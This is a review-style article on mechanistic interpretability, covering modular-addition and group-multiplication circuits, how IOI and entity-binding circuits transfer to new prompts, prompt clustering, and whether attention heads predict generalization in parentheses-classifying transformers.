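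Networks trained on addition modulo 66, a composite number, preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets. McCracken and colleagues treat this as strong evidence for their account, but early signs of the preference helped lead them to the theory, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance. MLPs with one hidden layer and no learned embedding are an exception to the logarithmic rule. The number of frequencies they use is about half the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces it so much.

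Their account mostly leaves the clock–pizza division alone, because two networks can share an abstract algorithm and still compute its steps differently.

### Discs and tori

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025), many of the same researchers challenged the division. For each neuron in a network's first hidden layer, they recorded the input on all 3,481 pairs and found the frequency that best described the pattern. They then clustered each network's neurons by frequency and applied principal component analysis to each cluster as a whole.

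They did this for a clock and a pizza downloaded from Zhong and colleagues' own collection. In the cluster they examined in each network, two components explained more than 99 percent of the variance, and the points formed the same filled disc. The pizza's averaging produces this disc, but a clock should have produced a circle at this stage, because its attention layer should already have added the angles.

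A theorem explains why a cluster takes this shape. It assumes that each neuron receives a sum of two waves,

N(a, b) = cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R),

where the phases φ_L and φ_R determine which values of a and b excite it most. If a neuron's two phases are equal, we can call both of them φ and rewrite the sum as

N(a, b) = cos φ × (cos wa + cos wb) − sin φ × (sin wa + sin wb).

The neurons' inputs depend on only the two quantities in parentheses, however many neurons the cluster contains. These quantities are twice the coordinates of the pizza's average, so the cluster forms a disc. If the phases differ, the neurons' inputs depend on four quantities: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. The cluster then forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for a and one for b.

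Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found tori in MLPs that receive the two embeddings concatenated (joined end to end) instead of added. In the cluster they examined, four components each explained about a quarter of the variance. They then trained 703 networks of each of four types. Neurons had equal phases in networks that add the embeddings and nearly equal phases in both kinds of transformer, but their phases varied widely in the concatenating networks.

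The theorem rules out a pure clock only because it assumes that neurons receive sums of waves, so the case against clocks depends on how well that assumption fits trained networks. The theorem also draws a sharper boundary between discs and tori than exists in practice. Strictly, any difference between the phases requires all four quantities, and many neurons in the transformers have slightly different phases. Calling the result a disc therefore means judging that two components come close enough.

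### What each division predicted

On the disc, a point's distance from the center is 2|cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on how far apart a and b are, while on the torus every point is √2 from the center. Neurons in a disc should therefore respond more strongly when a and b are close together, and neurons in a torus should respond about equally to all pairs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did not use this difference to define the two shapes.

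According to the older division, dependence on a − b marks a network as a pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found this dependence in the published clock as well. In the clock, the pizza and an MLP that added its embeddings, the summed activity of a whole cluster was strongest where a and b were close and weaker where they were farther apart. In the MLP that concatenated its embeddings, it was almost even. The disc–torus division predicted all four results, while the clock–pizza division failed to predict the clock's.

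It also fits networks that other researchers trained. Sager and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on concatenated inputs, using a modulus of 31 and various training methods. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in every run they checked. They concluded that none of their networks were pizzas, but they did not look for a torus, which would explain the result. Zhong and colleagues noticed in 2023 that concatenating the embeddings gave radically different behavior, but they could not explain it with either of their algorithms.

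The older division still captures some differences between the networks. Zhong and colleagues' learned-attention network had a distance irrelevance of 0.85, so its final scores depended on distance much less than activity in a disc would suggest. The theorem also doesn't explain why that network's accuracy was unaffected by a − b when only one circle was left. In the larger sample, the two kinds of transformer overlapped substantially in distance irrelevance, but gradient symmetricity separated them better. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say that the two are very close under all metrics, yet in one of their tables they describe the difference in gradient symmetricity as very strong.

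A likely reason is that learned attention does a little of the multiplication that a clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a few neurons in these networks that respond partly to the summed angle. The two kinds of transformer therefore seem to share most, but not all, of their mechanism. Someone could reasonably treat them as one kind when predicting first-layer activity, but might still need to separate them when predicting the effect of removing circles.

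Knowing the architecture isn't always enough to predict the phases, either. Zhong and colleagues trained networks that had a separate embedding for each input and added the two embeddings together. These networks can represent the same functions as networks that concatenate the embeddings, but they behaved like networks with one shared embedding. We can use the theorem to work out what follows from a network's phases, but not to predict which phases it will learn.

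### The same dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is a simple case of group multiplication. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, subject to a few conditions. Another example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve any such task with matrices. Mathematicians can represent each element g of a group by a matrix ρ(g), so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. On this account, a network works in three steps:

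1. It converts a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. It multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. It scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace is largest when c = ab.

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), which is twice the clock's score. A group's irreducible representations are those that do not break down into smaller ones, and in modular addition they correspond to the frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues found that a combination of traces from two irreducible representations explained 85 percent of the variance in the network's scores for S₅, and that removing the rest did not affect performance. Different training runs used different representations, so the researchers concluded that universality holds for the general algorithm but not for the particular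 circuits.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons responded to cosets, such as all the rearrangements that move object 1 to position 5. The contributions of the two inputs cancel when their product belongs to the neuron's coset, so the neuron mostly fires when the product is outside that coset. With 25 combinations of object and position, the network can determine the whole rearrangement by elimination. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, apart from a simple circuit that tracks whether a rearrangement is even or odd.

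Stander and colleagues supported this with interventions on 128 networks. Because the mechanism depends on two contributions canceling, reversing the signs of both should preserve accuracy, while reversing only one should make the network fail. Accuracy was 100 percent with both reversed and 0 percent with one reversed. Replacing each neuron's activation function with an absolute value, which should make the neuron better at detecting cancellation, reduced the networks' already tiny error by a factor of several million. They also showed that counting shared cosets produces scores that correlate with the traces, so Chughtai and colleagues' evidence about the output could not distinguish the two accounts.

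Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both sides had described the neurons correctly. In every network they examined, neurons drew on a single irreducible representation and responded to cosets. But neither account fully explained how the neurons worked together. Wu and colleagues proposed that the networks learn a set of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. For one four-dimensional representation of S₅, this can be a set of five evenly spaced vectors. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors, so at least 25 in this case.

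This explained a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Two of the representations of S₅ have four dimensions, but networks learn one of them much more often. The smallest set of vectors has 5 members for the common one and 10 for the rare one, so the rare one needs at least 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the common one. How often networks learned each representation followed the size of its smallest set rather than its number of dimensions, which neither earlier account had predicted.

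To test the explanations more strictly, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs of a network's minimum accuracy. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealized network, then calculates how far the real one could depart from it. A good explanation should guarantee a high accuracy with less computation than testing every input. Across 100 networks trained on S₅, the coset explanation guaranteed 0 percent accuracy for all of them. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to test every input.

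For roughly half the networks, the new explanation also gave a guarantee of 0 percent. Many of these networks departed from the proposed structure, for instance because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues therefore don't claim to understand them, although they are the same size as the others, learned the same task and answer correctly. A guarantee of 0 percent is weaker evidence against an explanation than a high guarantee is for it, because the calculation may be too pessimistic.

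Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results went in the same direction as before. So passing those tests was not strong evidence for the coset explanation. An intervention can distinguish two explanations only if they predict different results, and researchers cannot check that for an explanation nobody has thought of.

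### Choosing a level of description

The most general description of a mechanism can be worse for prediction than a narrower one. McCracken and colleagues describe an approximate remainder algorithm that covers clocks, pizzas and concatenating networks, and they conjecture that something similar holds for all groups. But because the algorithm covers all of these networks, we can't use it to predict how they differ. If we learn that a network uses it, we can roughly predict how many frequencies to expect, but not whether the network's neurons respond less when a and b are far apart.

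Whether it helps to divide networks more finely depends on the property being predicted. Sager and colleagues changed the training method so that every neuron received a learning signal of the same size. The networks still computed with the same waves, but the effective number of neurons in the first hidden layer rose from about 154 to 254, out of 256. Networks that spread the computation over more neurons coped better when neurons were deleted at random, while those that used fewer neurons later learned subtraction about twice as fast. Predicting either result would require knowing the size of the circuit, so "same algorithm" would be too coarse a category.

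Another advantage of grouping neurons by frequency is that theorists can explain why training produces these groups. He, Wang and colleagues studied a simplified two-layer network trained on a group's complete multiplication table in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026). They proved that, from almost any random starting point, each neuron ends up with a single irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, in some cases), which for modular addition means a single frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains why a neuron's output phase tends toward twice its input phase when the weights start small. These results provide the kind of common cause that Boyd's theory of natural kinds requires. They support Chughtai and colleagues' observation that neurons specialize in one representation, but not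 their claim that the network multiplies matrices.

A level of description is better for projecting a given property if its categories are just fine enough that the property varies little within each one. In the first hidden layer, whether a neuron's phases are equal largely determines how its activity depends on a − b, and knowing whether attention was learned or fixed adds little. Phases are therefore a better basis than attention for predicting this property in a new network. They are not the right basis for every property. For example, knowing them would not tell an engineer how many neurons a network can lose.

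## Whether prompt clusters hold for new prompts

Researchers can run a modular addition network on every possible input, but a language model accepts far too many prompts for that. So they find a circuit using a few hundred prompts and check whether it also works on others. The most studied case is indirect object identification (IOI).

### The original IOI circuit on altered prompts

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, mapped the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the park, John gave a ball to". They generated their prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and GPT-2 preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time. The circuit contains 26 attention heads, which appeared to carry out a three-step algorithm:

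1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that appears more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

This algorithm does not determine an answer when both names appear twice. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested such prompts by inserting a remark such as "Mary was happy" between the two halves of the sentence. A second variant mentioned Mary a third time. GPT-2 still rated "Mary" more likely than the other name on about 89 percent of the prompts in the first variant.

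The table shows the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" for the model and the original circuit. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's.

| Prompts | Intact model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| One extra "Mary" | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Two extra "Marys" | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit outperformed the model because researchers evaluate a circuit by ablating everything outside it. In the original prompts, "John" was the only repeated name, so the circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but no such path from a second "Mary". The ablation therefore removes the information that "Mary" is repeated too. The circuit suppresses only "John" and answers with more confidence than the intact model, which detects both repetitions.

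Nainani and colleagues then searched for new circuits on the altered prompts. They found the same 26 heads and all 110 of the original edges, plus 10 new edges for each extra "Mary". With these edges, faithfulness was 0.77 for one extra mention and 0.78 for two. They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. The list of heads does, but using the original circuit to predict the model's confidence would have overestimated it by more than a factor of two on the last set of prompts. The three-step algorithm also didn't generalize, since it can't explain how the model chooses between two repeated names.

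### Transfer between variants of a task

Rai and colleagues ran a much larger test with their 32 task variants. They paired variants that differ in one respect and found a circuit on each. They then asked whether a circuit borrowed from one variant did as well on the other variant's held-out prompts as the circuit found there:

shortfall = faithfulness of the variant's own circuit − faithfulness of the borrowed circuit

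A transfer failed if the shortfall was too large to attribute to the choice of test prompts. Each variant's threshold came from 2,000 comparisons, each between the same circuit's scores on two random resamples of the variant's 200 test prompts. The threshold was the difference that 95 percent of these comparisons stayed within, typically about 0.06. Each pair of variants used the larger of its two thresholds.

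| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in fewer than a third of the 136 pairs. However, 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeating list of names, every circuit transferred. Induction heads probably account for much of the model's performance on that task, and they follow the same rule whatever the names are.

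Three of the four IOI failures in both directions, one in each model, came from replacing names with labels such as "Person X". The three entity-binding failures all involved questions about the last of eight objects.

The largest shortfall that Rai and colleagues discuss also involves the last object. On Qwen, the circuit from first-object questions scored 0.27 on eighth-object questions, compared with 0.93 for the eighth-object circuit. (Their main text gives 0.93 as the first-object circuit's score on its own prompts, but their full results list 0.80.) The eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 on first-object questions, so this pair counts as a one-way transfer.

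Rai and colleagues suggest that in a one-way transfer, one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may partly overlap. In some cases, though, the search simply found a poor circuit for one of the variants. On Qwen, the circuit from three-object lists scored only 0.41 on those lists, while circuits from every other length scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on them. The three-object circuit also fell well short on every other length. All six pairs that include it therefore count as one-way, even if Qwen handles every length in the same way. The noise threshold doesn't guard against this, because it accounts for sampling variation in the test prompts but not in the prompts used to find the circuit.

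The test also counts scores above 1 as successes, and the IOI circuit's score of 2.59 on Nainani and colleagues' prompts shows why that is risky. Small differences can also change the result. In three of the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, one of the two shortfalls exceeded the threshold by about 0.02 or less. The counts are good evidence that circuits often fit one variant better than another, but weaker evidence about how many mechanisms there are.

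Studies of other tasks have also found partial transfer. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes a circuit for subject–verb agreement that researchers evaluated mainly on 16 nouns and six verb forms. They changed the circuit's activations to make the model favor a plural verb instead of a singular one, or the reverse. This moved the model 82 percent of the way to the preference it shows when the subject really has that number for 13 new subjects, and 85 percent for 36 new pairs of verbs. The circuit also worked with most changes to the sentence, but not when an adverb followed the noun that separates the subject from its verb. Activations from other templates worked in the simplest template, but activations from the simplest template did not work in the others, similar to the one-way transfers above.

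*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examines circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and nonliving things. The circuits mostly transferred when either the texts or the type of answer changed, but often failed when both changed. The intact models could still do the task in those cases, so the failures came from the circuits.

Circuits that share more edges do not necessarily transfer better. Among Rai and colleagues' pairs, the median overlap (the share of the two circuits' combined edges that appear in both) was 0.54 when both circuits transferred, 0.55 when only one did, and 0.45 when neither did. Circuits found on two separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) reports a similar result for 13 relations between sentences, such as one sentence giving the reason for another. Each pair of circuits shared 80 to 120 of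 their top 200 edges, but pairs that shared more did not transfer better. This is a problem for clustering prompts by how much their important edges overlap.

### Clusters compared with random groups

Rai and colleagues use the clustering procedure described earlier as part of a method they call Data-driven Circuit Discovery. The procedure groups prompts by which edges matter most. For example, if four edges hold 60, 30, 9 and 1 percent of a prompt's total attribution, the first three reach the 99 percent cutoff and count equally, and the fourth is ignored. The researchers then find one circuit for each group and test it on prompts they had set aside.

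As a control, they randomly divided the same prompts into groups the same sizes as the clusters and found a circuit for each group. Any large dataset will yield several circuits that work better on some prompts than on others, so clustering is useful only if it reveals more structure than random division does.

When the prompts came from a mixture of tasks, every cluster in all three models contained prompts from only one task. On GPT-2, circuits from the sequence-completion clusters scored near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and circuits from the IOI clusters scored near zero on almost all sequence-completion prompts. Circuits from the random groups, which mixed the tasks, worked on both.

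Within a single task, clustering had a smaller advantage over random grouping. Rai and colleagues first looked at the seven pairs of variants where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. Clustering put all of the IOI prompts and 87 to 99 percent of the entity-binding prompts into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with an expected 50 percent for random groups. The clusters' circuits clearly divided the variants in four of the seven pairs, while the random groups' circuits divided them in two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

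Even these results depended on outside information, because the researchers set the number of clusters to the number of variants. When they used the gap statistic to choose the number instead, they got a median of ten clusters for data with two or three variants.

The clustering also separated prompts that did not need separate circuits. On Llama, 199 of the 200 prompts in one cluster came from a single variant of sequence completion, although every pair of circuits for that task transferred in both directions. The cluster reflected a difference in the prompts or their attribution scores that had little effect on which circuit worked. A clean boundary between clusters is therefore weak evidence of different mechanisms unless the circuits on either side also behave differently.

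None of this solves the problem of how to place a new prompt in a cluster. To check that their circuits covered the test data, Rai and colleagues took the highest score any circuit achieved on each test prompt. This can show that at least one circuit works on a given prompt, but only after they have tried them all.

### Name order in GPT-2

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* traced a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that a model answered correctly. The method started with the components that directly raise the correct name's score. For each attention head in the circuit, it removed signals from earlier components, strongest first, until the head stopped attending to the word it had been attending to. It counted the removed signals as causes of the head's attention, then repeated the procedure for the components that sent them.

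GPT-2's circuits split cleanly into two clusters by name order. One is for prompts where the correct name comes first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave", and the other is for prompts where it comes second, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave". Pythia 160M's circuits instead formed smaller clusters based on the template's wording, such as whether the sentence opened with "While" or "Then".

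In both of GPT-2's clusters, the same name-mover head copies the answer, but it receives very different signals in each. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it with a feature that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". When it comes first, that cue isn't available, and the circuit relies on more general signs of sentence structure. The labels are only suggestive, since a language model both wrote and judged them.

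Other researchers found signs of the same division in GPT-2 by different methods. After removing a three-edge chain, Chen and colleagues found good circuits only when they separated the two name orders. Nainani and colleagues found that GPT-2 did better on their altered prompts when the correct name came first, and that one early head attended mainly to whichever name came first. Rai and colleagues' clusters on GPT-2 also roughly followed name order. On prompts with the correct name second, the circuit they found from those prompts scored 0.85, while their circuit from prompts with the correct name first scored only 0.52. This agreement is some of the best evidence that a division between prompts reflects the model rather than one method.

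The division between name orders does not hold in Pythia, and Rai and colleagues' method put both orders in the same cluster on Qwen and Llama. In mGPT, a multilingual model, name order was again the main division, and it held in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Within each name order, the circuits formed smaller groups by language. A researcher who had found the division using only English prompts would have been right to expect it in the other three languages.

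The tracing method needs no counterfactual, which also makes it easier to place a new prompt in a cluster. A researcher could trace the new prompt's circuit and compare it with a representative circuit from each cluster. But the paper reports no test of whether cluster membership predicts anything about held-out prompts. The clusters exclude prompts that the model got wrong, so they are poorly suited to predicting failures.

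### Entity binding as a mixture

Some early studies of entity binding used prompts with only two or three pairs, such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" Researchers concluded that models use the position of the pair in question, here the second, to retrieve the name. Studies with seven pairs also found this mechanism, but it predicted the models' behavior poorly. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that the mechanism becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists. In a list of two or three, nearly every pair is either first or last, so the shortest prompts could hardly have revealed the problem.

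They proposed that models combine the positional mechanism with two others. The lexical mechanism looks for the pair that contains the word in the question. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which an earlier step has already retrieved. To separate the three, they designed pairs of prompts like these:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
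- **Counterfactual:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers copied the model's activation at the last token of the counterfactual prompt into its run on the original prompt, just before the layer where retrieval begins. Each mechanism would produce a different answer after this change.

| Mechanism | What the copied activation specifies | Answer on the original prompt |
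|---|---|---|
| Positional | the second pair | jam |
| Lexical | the pair containing "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | the word "pie" | pie |
| None of the three | nothing relevant | tea |

When the list had 20 groups of words, Google's Gemma-2 2B relied on position at the beginning and end. In the middle, the positional mechanism alone accounted for only about 20 percent of the model's answers. It still had some influence there, since many answers that no mechanism predicted came from nearby positions. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms contributed more in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mix in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

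They then built a causal model, a simplified description of the computation, that combines the three mechanisms and adjusts their influence by position. Its predictions reached 95 percent agreement with the language model's next-token probabilities. The causal model also held for much longer inputs with ordinary text between the groups. The finding that models retrieve words by position carried over from short lists to long ones only when it took account of how the mechanisms vary with position.

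This may explain why Rai and colleagues' clusters were clearest for objects at the ends of the list. On Qwen, one cluster contained only questions about the first object, and 56 of the 58 questions in another were about the last. Questions about the middle positions were spread across the other clusters. If prompts differ only by degree in how much they use each mechanism, k-means will divide them into groups even though no natural boundaries separate them. Describing prompts by position would then give better predictions than any set of clusters.

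The two studies' results are not entirely consistent. If the first and last positions both rely on the positional mechanism, we might expect their circuits to transfer to each other, but neither circuit transferred on Llama and only one did on Qwen. The models may represent the two ends of a list with different components even if they use both ends in the same way.

### Findings that hold for almost any prompt

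Even if a finding holds for every new member of a group, it isn't evidence that the group is distinctive if it holds for everything else too. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* measured both how consistent circuits are within a task and how specific they are to it. It traced a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the top 10 percent of components, and defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the prompts' circuits.

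For attention heads and MLP blocks, the task's circuit covered a median of 89 percent of a single prompt's circuit, so someone who knew the task's circuit could predict most of the important components for another prompt. But these components were mostly important for every task. On 200 held-out prompts, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit.

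Circuits made of individual neurons had the opposite problem. The task's circuit covered a median of only 4 percent of a single prompt's circuit, so it predicted little about which neurons the next prompt would use. But removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did. The exception was IOI, where removing the neuron circuit did not change accuracy.

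These results make Nainani and colleagues' evidence of reuse harder to interpret. Finding the same 26 heads on the altered prompts would be stronger evidence if unrelated prompts did not also use them. Earlier researchers found that in GPT-2 Medium, the IOI circuit shared 78 percent of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about the colors of objects. The new edges that Nainani and colleagues found are more informative, because the repeated "Mary" explains why the model needs them.

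The circuits found also depend on the attribution method. Two methods produced component circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, lower than the 0.56 overlap between circuits that one of them, EAP-IG, found for different tasks. Rai and colleagues used EAP-IG scores to form their clusters, so another method might have produced different ones.

### Clustering a model's answers

The studies above mostly start from a task with one correct answer. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, instead clustered many sampled answers to the same prompt. They generated 500 answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

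They described each answer in two ways, by its meaning and by the features in the prompt that contributed to it. Their algorithm then looks for clusters that minimize

L = H + β × (γ × D_meaning + (1 − γ) × D_mechanism)

H is the entropy of the cluster sizes, which penalizes having many clusters. The two D terms measure how far answers lie from the center of their cluster in meaning and in mechanism. Raising β makes the algorithm form more clusters, and γ sets the weight given to meaning. Unlike k-means, the algorithm does not need the number of clusters in advance, but choosing β has much the same effect as setting that number.

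For a question about who sang a song, a low β gave three clusters that differed in style. One contained formatted answers naming a solo artist, another contained more detailed descriptions of bands, and the third contained answers with little formatting. The artists named within each cluster varied widely, and the model had made many of them up. Cases like this lead pluralists to ask what a cluster is for, since these clusters could help predict an answer's style but would be little help in predicting whether it was correct.

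Cho and colleagues tested whether a cluster reflected causes by finding the five or ten features that contributed most to its most central answer. They strengthened or weakened those features and measured the effect on the model's scores for answers in the cluster. The correlation between the strength of the change and its effect ranged from 0.20 to 0.35 across settings. It was 0.10 to 0.22 when they used a random answer from the same cluster, and close to zero when they formed the clusters by meaning alone.

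A case study of two clusters measured how strengthening features changed the scores of answers that had not been used to choose those features. For answers about who funded a television program, strengthening the central answer's features raised scores by 0.60, compared with 0.07 for a random answer's features. For answers saying that a program was not widely recognized, the changes were 0.24 and −0.01.

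This is direct evidence that a finding about one member of a cluster can apply to others, although the correlations are modest and the case study is small. Cho and colleagues did not compare their clusters with random groups in the steering test, or with clusters based on mechanism alone. The result also can't yet extend to new prompts, because each feature is tied to a word position in one prompt. A differently worded question would need a rule for matching its positions to the original ones.

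### How far the tests reached

The table uses the four grades of unseen input introduced earlier: held-out prompts from the same source (1), new variants of the task (2), inputs on which previously equivalent rules disagree (3), and rare or adversarial inputs (4).

| Study | New inputs | Highest grade | How the groups were formed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | IOI prompts that repeat the correct name | 2 for the circuit, 3 for the algorithm | task definition |
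| Rai and colleagues, transfer test | other variants of the task | 2 | task variants |
| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | longer inputs with ordinary text | 2 | task definition |
| *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* | new words and templates | 2 | task definition |
| *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* | new texts and types of answer | 2 | task definition |
| *Discursive Circuits* | other datasets and relations | 2 | sentence relations |
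| *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* | held-out prompts | 1 | task definition |
| Rai and colleagues, clusters | held-out prompts from the same mixture | 1 | clustering |
| Cho and colleagues | other answers to the same prompt | 1 at most | clustering |
| *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* | no held-out test | none | clustering |

The altered IOI prompts reach Grade 3 for the algorithm because they distinguish two rules that give the same answers on the original prompts: "output the name that appears once" and "output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause". No study in the table reached Grade 4.

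The tests that went beyond Grade 1 all used groups that people had defined in advance, so it is easy to tell whether a new prompt belongs, for example by checking whether a question asks about the eighth object. The clustering studies did not test a membership rule on a new variant, so a cluster's performance there is unknown. Clusters might still hold where task labels failed to transfer, because Rai and colleagues introduced clustering to separate prompts that a task label lumps together. But within a task, clusters often did no better than random groups, so there is little reason yet to expect this.

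## Whether internal patterns predict behavior on a new distribution

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tested inputs on which two rules that agree on familiar data give different answers, which the clustering studies did not do. It studied groups of models instead of groups of prompts. The researchers trained 270 small transformers, examined their attention on familiar inputs, and tested whether this predicted how each model would treat a new kind of input.

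### Counting and nesting

The models had to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid in the task introduced earlier, where a counting rule and a nesting rule both fit the training data. Besides equal counts, the nesting rule requires that closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones at any point, reading from left to right. A running total shows where "())(" breaks it:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
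|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The total ends at 0, so the counting rule accepts the string. The nesting rule rejects it because the total falls to −1 at the third position, and a negative total at any position is a violation.

Half of the training strings satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, and half satisfied neither. The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, random seed and weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training. All 270 models classified at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly. The researchers then gave them 1,000 strings like "())(", with equal counts but broken nesting. A model that only counts accepts all of these, while one that follows the nesting rule rejects them all.

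When the researchers plotted the models by their answers, they saw a counting cluster, a nesting cluster and a small third cluster. They take this as evidence that models either follow a rule or don't, with little in between. The counts fit that view less well, since 66 models accepted every new string, but only three rejected every one and only 28 rejected at least 90 percent. Three-layer models varied especially widely. The plotting technique, t-SNE, can also exaggerate the gaps between groups.

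The third cluster is easier to verify. Its 18 models accepted new strings that began with "(" and rejected those that began with ")". They can't have relied on this heuristic for familiar strings, because it would have accepted about half of the invalid ones. Their accuracy on familiar strings therefore didn't reveal it.

The researchers suggest that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit, a mechanism that a model needs early in training but not at the end. On their account, the model learned to suppress this circuit on familiar strings, but the suppression did not carry over to new ones. All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which tends to remove weights that no longer help. Every one-layer model trained with weight decay learned to count, and many one-layer models that ended up counting seemed to pass through a first-symbol stage. This evidence is suggestive,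 but the researchers did not isolate the circuit.

### Heads that track violations

Each model gives its answer at a token that marks the end of the string. The researchers measured how much attention each head directs from that token to each parenthesis. A head tracks violations on a string if every violation receives more attention than every other position, or if every violation receives less. A "hierarchical" head does this on at least 80 percent of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Nearly all such heads were of two types:

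- **Violation-detecting heads** consistently give violations more attention.
- **Sign-matching heads** give violations more attention if the last position in the string is a violation, and less attention if it isn't.

Violation-detecting and sign-matching heads both favor the last two positions of "()))", where the running totals are 1, 0, −1 and −2. On "())(", a violation-detecting head favors the third position and a sign-matching head favors the other three. Among models that had hierarchical heads on familiar strings, 81 percent had only sign-matching heads, 9 percent had only violation-detecting heads, and 8 percent had both.

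The researchers expected models with hierarchical heads to apply the nesting rule to new strings. No one-layer model had such a head or learned the nesting rule. Among the two- and three-layer models, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings. But only 68 percent of the models that rejected most of them had such a head, so lacking one was much weaker evidence that a model would count instead.

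The researchers also compared the heads with other predictors of which models would nest. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so 0.5 is chance.

| Predictor | New models, settings seen before | New models, settings not seen before |
|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
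| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When earlier models with the same depth, number of heads and weight decay were available, predictions based on their behavior were more accurate without the attention patterns. The patterns helped when the settings were new. But general statistics that don't measure nesting, such as the largest attention weight, predicted behavior about as well as the hierarchical heads did. Attention clearly carries information about a model's rule, but "hierarchical head" may not be the best category for extracting it.

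### When the heads changed roles

The totals in the new strings always end at 0, so the last position is never a violation. A sign-matching head should therefore favor positions that aren't violations. However, 25 percent of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favored violations on new ones. The category predicted the model's rule better than it predicted the head's behavior.

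To test what the heads contribute, the researchers ablated attention by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. This made models with violation-detecting heads reject fewer of the new strings, as expected if those heads help implement the nesting rule. Models with sign-matching heads rejected more, so these heads seemed to interfere with nesting even though their presence predicted it. Ablating one head at a time or replacing each head's attention with its average pattern had weaker effects in the same directions.

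This surprising result holds only for heads that the researchers classified by their behavior on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as they did to make the predictions, ablating either type tended to lower accuracy. The two groupings overlap but differ, partly because some heads switch type on the new strings. The experiment shows that a head type can accompany a rule and work against it, but not that the heads used to predict nesting in advance generally suppress it.

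Ablation lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and its effects on familiar and new strings had a correlation of 0.24. The researchers suggest that backup circuits compensate for the lost attention on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. The correlation may also be low because accuracy on familiar strings hardly changed, which leaves little variation to compare. Either way, a researcher who ablated attention only on familiar strings would have learned little about its role on new ones.

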